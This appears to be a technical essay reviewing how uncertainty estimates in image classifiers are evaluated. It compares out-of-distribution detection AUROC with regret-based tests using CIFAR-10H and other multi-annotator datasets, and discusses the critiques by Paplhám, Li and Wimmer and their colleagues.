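Flagging the night photographs catches 60% of the OOD inputs at the cost of false alarms on 2% of the ID inputs. The rare species come next, with another 20% for another 8%. Flagging the rare species first would catch fewer OOD inputs for the same number of false alarms. The lemma says that this holds in general. The score that catches the most OOD inputs at every false-positive rate is the likelihood ratio,

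p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x),

where the two densities describe how common the input x is in each distribution. This score also has the highest possible AUROC.

The calculation did not use the regret column. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, the ratio depends only on the inputs, so it would be the same if the photographs had other labels or the classifier had another loss. In the example, the ratio has an AUROC of 0.87. A perfect measure of regret ranks the rare species above the night photographs and has an AUROC of 0.83. If the second collection had 20% common species, 70% rare species and 10% night photographs, the ratios would be 0.22, 8.75 and 5. The perfect measure of regret would then rank the groups in the best possible order, although neither the classifier nor its regret has changed.

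VARROC-OOD is a slight exception because it leaves out the ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If e(x) is the probability of a mistake, the best score for this version is

p_OOD(x) / [p_ID(x) · (1 − e(x))].

An input that the classifier gets wrong half the time therefore has twice the plain ratio. The labels now affect the ranking a little, but for a fairly accurate classifier, the densities still determine most of it.

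Knowing the training distribution perfectly would not be enough to compute the likelihood ratio. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is one number. The ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and the OOD inputs with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio rises steadily with the input, so the best detector flags the largest numbers, with an AUROC of 0.921. A detector that flags inputs with a low ID density has an AUROC of 0.855, because it also flags numbers such as −3. Values near −3 are rare in the ID data but about 3,000 times rarer in the OOD data.

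### Testing the scores against regret

Most datasets have one label per image, which isn't enough to estimate the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled each image. The main one, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated each class's share of an image's labels as its true probability and computed each classifier's regret on each image.

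Their regret test works like a risk–coverage curve. The tester accepts the images with the lowest epistemic scores first and records the average regret of the accepted images at each level of coverage. The tester then rescales the area under this curve so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

They compared fourteen methods using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over three training runs. CIFAR-100 was the near OOD dataset, and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 were the far OOD datasets. The table shows six of the methods, with their ranks among the fourteen in brackets. The regret is for log loss. Evidential networks output a distribution over softmax vectors directly. Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, uses the density of a network's internal features.

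| Method | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC | Regret area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.872 (4) | 0.907 (3) | 0.476 (7) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) |
| MC dropout (rate 10%) | 0.834 (8) | 0.874 (8) | 0.540 (10) |

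Across fourteen methods, the rank correlation between identifying regret and detecting OOD inputs is 0.18 for the near dataset and 0.04 for the far ones. Neither is significantly different from zero, which would take a correlation of at least 0.53 with this many methods. The deep ensemble, for example, is best at near OOD detection but eighth at identifying regret, while SWAG is second at identifying regret but eleventh at near OOD detection. Unstable rankings can't explain the low correlations, because the regret rankings from two training runs correlate at 0.93 on average, and the near and far OOD rankings correlate at 0.92.

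Some of the fourteen methods use neither MI nor variance, so the overall correlations might not apply to scores from sampled predictions. Nine are ensembles or make random changes to one network. Among these nine, the rank correlations calculated from the published results are −0.02 with near OOD detection and −0.27 with far OOD detection. Nine methods are too few to show that either correlation differs from zero, but the results don't suggest stronger agreement than among all fourteen.

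The choice of loss matters more. The correlations for near and far OOD detection are 0.34 and 0.22 with the Brier loss, which corresponds to variance, and 0.53 and 0.34 with 0/1 loss. The regret rankings for different losses also agree poorly (0.25 to 0.44), so a claim that a method is good at identifying regret should name the loss.

Each method makes its own predictions, so each has its own regret to identify. Ashukha and colleagues raised this objection to comparing AUROCs for error detection. For example, the evidential network ranks the images best of the fourteen methods, but its regret is so large that it comes last if the area is not rescaled. Without rescaling, the correlations with OOD detection are 0.14 and 0.10, so the choice to rescale does not explain the disagreement.

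### Results on other datasets

Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison with fifteen methods on eight datasets from the DCIC collection, which includes microscope images, plankton and trees. On three datasets, the regret rankings changed too much between training runs to be useful. On the other five, the correlation between regret and OOD detection ranged from −0.05 to 0.52, with a median of 0.21. DDU had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921, but ranked fourteenth of fifteen at identifying regret.

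The agreement was better on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with several people's guesses of each person's age. Fourteen methods predicted a distribution over ages after training on the full distribution of guesses, and the correlations were 0.64 for near OOD detection and 0.47 for far. When Paplhám and colleagues instead trained the networks on one age per photograph, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.02 with the same test photographs and OOD datasets.

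They also tested active learning, which uses a score to choose the images that people should label next. MI was originally used for this purpose, as a measure of disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by active learning had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking by regret and 0.34 with the ranking by near OOD detection. Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of success at another.

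The regret figures also have limits. With fifty labels, an estimate of a true probability of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04. Log loss is especially sensitive to rare labels. If one person in fifty picks a class to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.0001, and everyone else picks its predicted class, the regret is 0.086 nats, even though that one label may have been a slip. The labels also depend on what people see in a small picture, and many people can make the same mistake.

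Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' labels are only a reference for the truth, and that they used one architecture per dataset and three training runs (five on APPA-REAL). The regret they measure also includes errors from the architecture or poor optimisation, which more data might not remove. But in one experiment, the average log-loss regret on CIFAR-10H fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 training labels to 0.59 with 10,000, so a large part of it is epistemic in the usual sense.

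### Why selective prediction agrees with regret

Selective prediction, also called selective classification, ranked the methods much as the regret test did. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on APPA-REAL, with a median of 0.81 on the five DCIC datasets with stable rankings. These correlations alone don't show that a tester can use selective prediction in place of regret.

Paplhám and colleagues attribute the agreement to the data and the classifiers. The best score for selective prediction is the total expected loss, which is the sum of the aleatoric part and the regret. On CIFAR-10H, regret makes up 69% of the total, and ranking the test images by regret gives almost the same order as ranking them by the total (correlation 0.99). A score that does well at one task is therefore very unlikely to do badly at the other.

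The two tasks can still require different rankings of individual images. Suppose people split evenly between cat and dog on one image, and the classifier also gives each a probability of 0.5. The total loss is 0.69 nats and the regret is zero. On another image, everyone sees a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. The total loss is 0.60 nats, all of it regret. Selective prediction should reject the first image before the second, while the regret test should rank the second ahead of the first.

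Images of the first kind become more important as classifiers learn the true probabilities. Training the DCIC networks on the full distribution of labels, instead of the most common label, lowered the median share of regret in the total loss from 59% to 37%. On Treeversity#6, a set of plant photographs, the share fell from 59% to 23%, and the correlation between the method rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.25. The regret ranking remained stable, with a correlation of 0.82 between runs.

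Another reason not to apply the figure of 0.96 to VARROC-ID is that it compares selective prediction and regret when both use log loss, whereas VARROC-ID counts each prediction only as right or wrong. The closest equivalent in the paper is selective prediction with 0/1 loss. On CIFAR-10H, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with regret under 0/1 loss but only 0.57 with regret under log loss. A method with a high VARROC-ID may therefore be good at finding images where a better classifier would choose another class, but less good at finding those where the probabilities are wrong.

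### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues criticise using any classifier's uncertainty for OOD detection. A classifier's outputs indicate which known class fits the input best, and uncertainty about that is different from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence, because its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles.

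Their experiments show that the scores can fail because of either the ID or the OOD images. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. These ID images have high label uncertainty, and the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped patterns had about the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet photographs, and all the scores they tried did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

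MI should avoid the first failure, since samples can agree that a photograph has two plausible labels. The second failure can still affect MI. Last-layer sampling methods change only what happens after the network's internal features, so if those features don't distinguish OOD images from familiar ones, the methods will treat them alike. Li and colleagues tested how well features separate the two groups by training a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They call the remaining gap to 1 irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

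Epistemic scores can detect unfamiliar inputs poorly even when the network's features contain the information needed to detect them. In Paplhám and colleagues' APPA-REAL test, the near OOD images were drawings, dolls and animals with detectable faces. A linear classifier trained on the network's features separated them from the real photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, while the epistemic scores of the fourteen methods had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.68. Part of the classifier's success came from the style of the source, because the same kind of classifier also picked out ordinary face photographs from that source with an AUROC of 0.94, but the features still contained a great deal of information that the scores did not use.

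Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right score for OOD detection because it shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited ID data, the posterior would concentrate on one model and MI would be zero everywhere, yet OOD inputs would still exist. In their three-class example, which uses a last-layer Laplace approximation, the sampled weights moved closer together as they added training data, and OOD detection fell to about the level of a single network.

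The argument shows that a user cannot tell from the size of MI whether an input is OOD, but its consequences for AUROC are less clear. The experiment used the maximum probability of the mean prediction, which approaches that of a single network as the samples converge, but MI depends on the differences between the samples. If all the variances in a last-layer model shrink in proportion to the amount of data, MI shrinks by about the same factor for every input, so the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, hardly changes.

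The posterior of a whole network also might not settle on one function. Unlimited photographs of cars and trucks determine the right output for both, but a flexible network could still give many different outputs for dogs. Wilson and colleagues' full-network sampling relies on this flexibility. The objection is therefore strongest for last-layer methods, which have fewer weights for the data to determine.

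### Whether MI measures ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues question whether MI measures epistemic uncertainty. They argue that such a measure should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent in a two-class problem by treating all probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. MI is then only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the samples give a probability of 0 and half give 1. That case rules out every value in between, so it reflects some knowledge. They conclude that MI measures conflict between the samples more than ignorance.

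Softmax variance has the same property. It is 0.083 for the evenly spread probabilities and 0.25 for the two extremes. It does pass their test, though, because it stays the same when the samples shift without spreading.

This behaviour is reasonable if MI is read as expected regret. The mean prediction is 0.5 in both cases. If the true probability is known to be either 0 or 1, the loss from predicting 0.5 is always a full bit higher than the loss from the best prediction. If the true probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, it is often close to 0.5, and the extra loss is then small. MI is the right measure for a user who wants to know how much extra loss to expect from the model's lack of knowledge, but it is a poor measure of how many possibilities the model has ruled out. OOD detection tests neither of these meanings, so it cannot show which is better.

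Another of their criticisms, that MI can fall when the samples spread out around the same mean, appears to be mistaken. Spreading the samples leaves the entropy of the mean unchanged and, because entropy is concave, cannot raise the average entropy of the samples, so MI cannot fall. The two distributions in their example also have different means.

Their doubts about splitting uncertainty into two parts have better support. The average entropy of the samples is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, so more data should not lower it. But when they trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10, this estimate started high and fell in three of the four cases, so it included some of the model's lack of knowledge.

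The split between MI and average entropy also depended on the sampling method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on irregular polygons. Uncertainty was higher on the polygons with both the Laplace approximation and the deep ensemble. With the Laplace approximation, nearly all of the increase was in MI, while with the deep ensemble, both MI and the average entropy of the members rose.

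### When the two estimates are correlated

Paplhám and colleagues report that a 2024 benchmark of nineteen methods by Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. We might expect MI and the average entropy to rank inputs differently if they measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues took the high correlations to mean that the two estimates capture the same uncertainty. An epistemic score might then have a high AUROC because it captures aleatoric uncertainty.

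Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be correlated too, for example because a classifier makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret was 0.87. A method that estimated both perfectly would have the same correlation, so a high correlation alone is not a sign of failure.

They propose a different test, which asks whether having two estimates helps. If a user limits both the total loss and the regret of the accepted predictions, the best score is

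(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x),

where A is the true aleatoric uncertainty, E is the regret, and λ lies between ½ and 1 depending on the limits. At ½ the score ranks inputs by total loss, and at 1 by regret alone. The Pareto gap measures how far a method's best weighted sum of its own two estimates falls short of these ideal scores. It is 0 for a perfect result and 1 for a random ranking.

The correlation between a model's two uncertainty estimates is a poor guide to how useful they are. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network had the smallest gap, 0.06, although its estimates had a correlation of 0.999. The deep ensemble's estimates were less correlated, at 0.77, but its gap was 0.26.

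This reply defends the estimates only in part, because current methods gained little from separate estimates even where these could have helped most. On Pig, another DCIC dataset, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16, so two good estimates should have been much better than one. For the typical method, combining the two estimates reduced the gap by only 4%, to 0.40. On Treeversity#6 the reduction was 9%.

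### What AUROC measures directly

These objections don't apply to someone who only wants to detect mistakes or unfamiliar inputs. A hospital that wants to send likely mistakes to a doctor can measure the AUROC for error detection, which also rewards a score for flagging ambiguous scans where the classifier's regret is zero. An operator who wants a plant classifier to flag photographs of animals can measure the AUROC for separating them from photographs of plants. The result is useful whatever the score is called, provided that the test images resemble those the classifier will receive in use.

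Hofman and colleagues take this view in their software, which evaluates uncertainty separately for each task instead of treating its quality as one property. Paplhám and Hüllermeier worked on both the software paper and the one on regret, and Hüllermeier also worked with Wimmer, so these conclusions are not fully independent.

The OOD test also checks whether the sampled predictions diverge on unfamiliar inputs, as the designers of Bayesian methods intend. An AUROC near 0.5 for MI or variance shows that any such divergence did not usefully rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones for that pair of datasets. Regret cannot replace this check, because it is undefined for inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

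Regret is the better test when someone must decide whether to improve the classifier. Retraining will not help with a scan that experts cannot agree on, but it may help where the experts agree and the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Checking whether a score separates these cases takes many human labels. CIFAR-10H used roughly half a million, about fifty for each of its 10,000 images.
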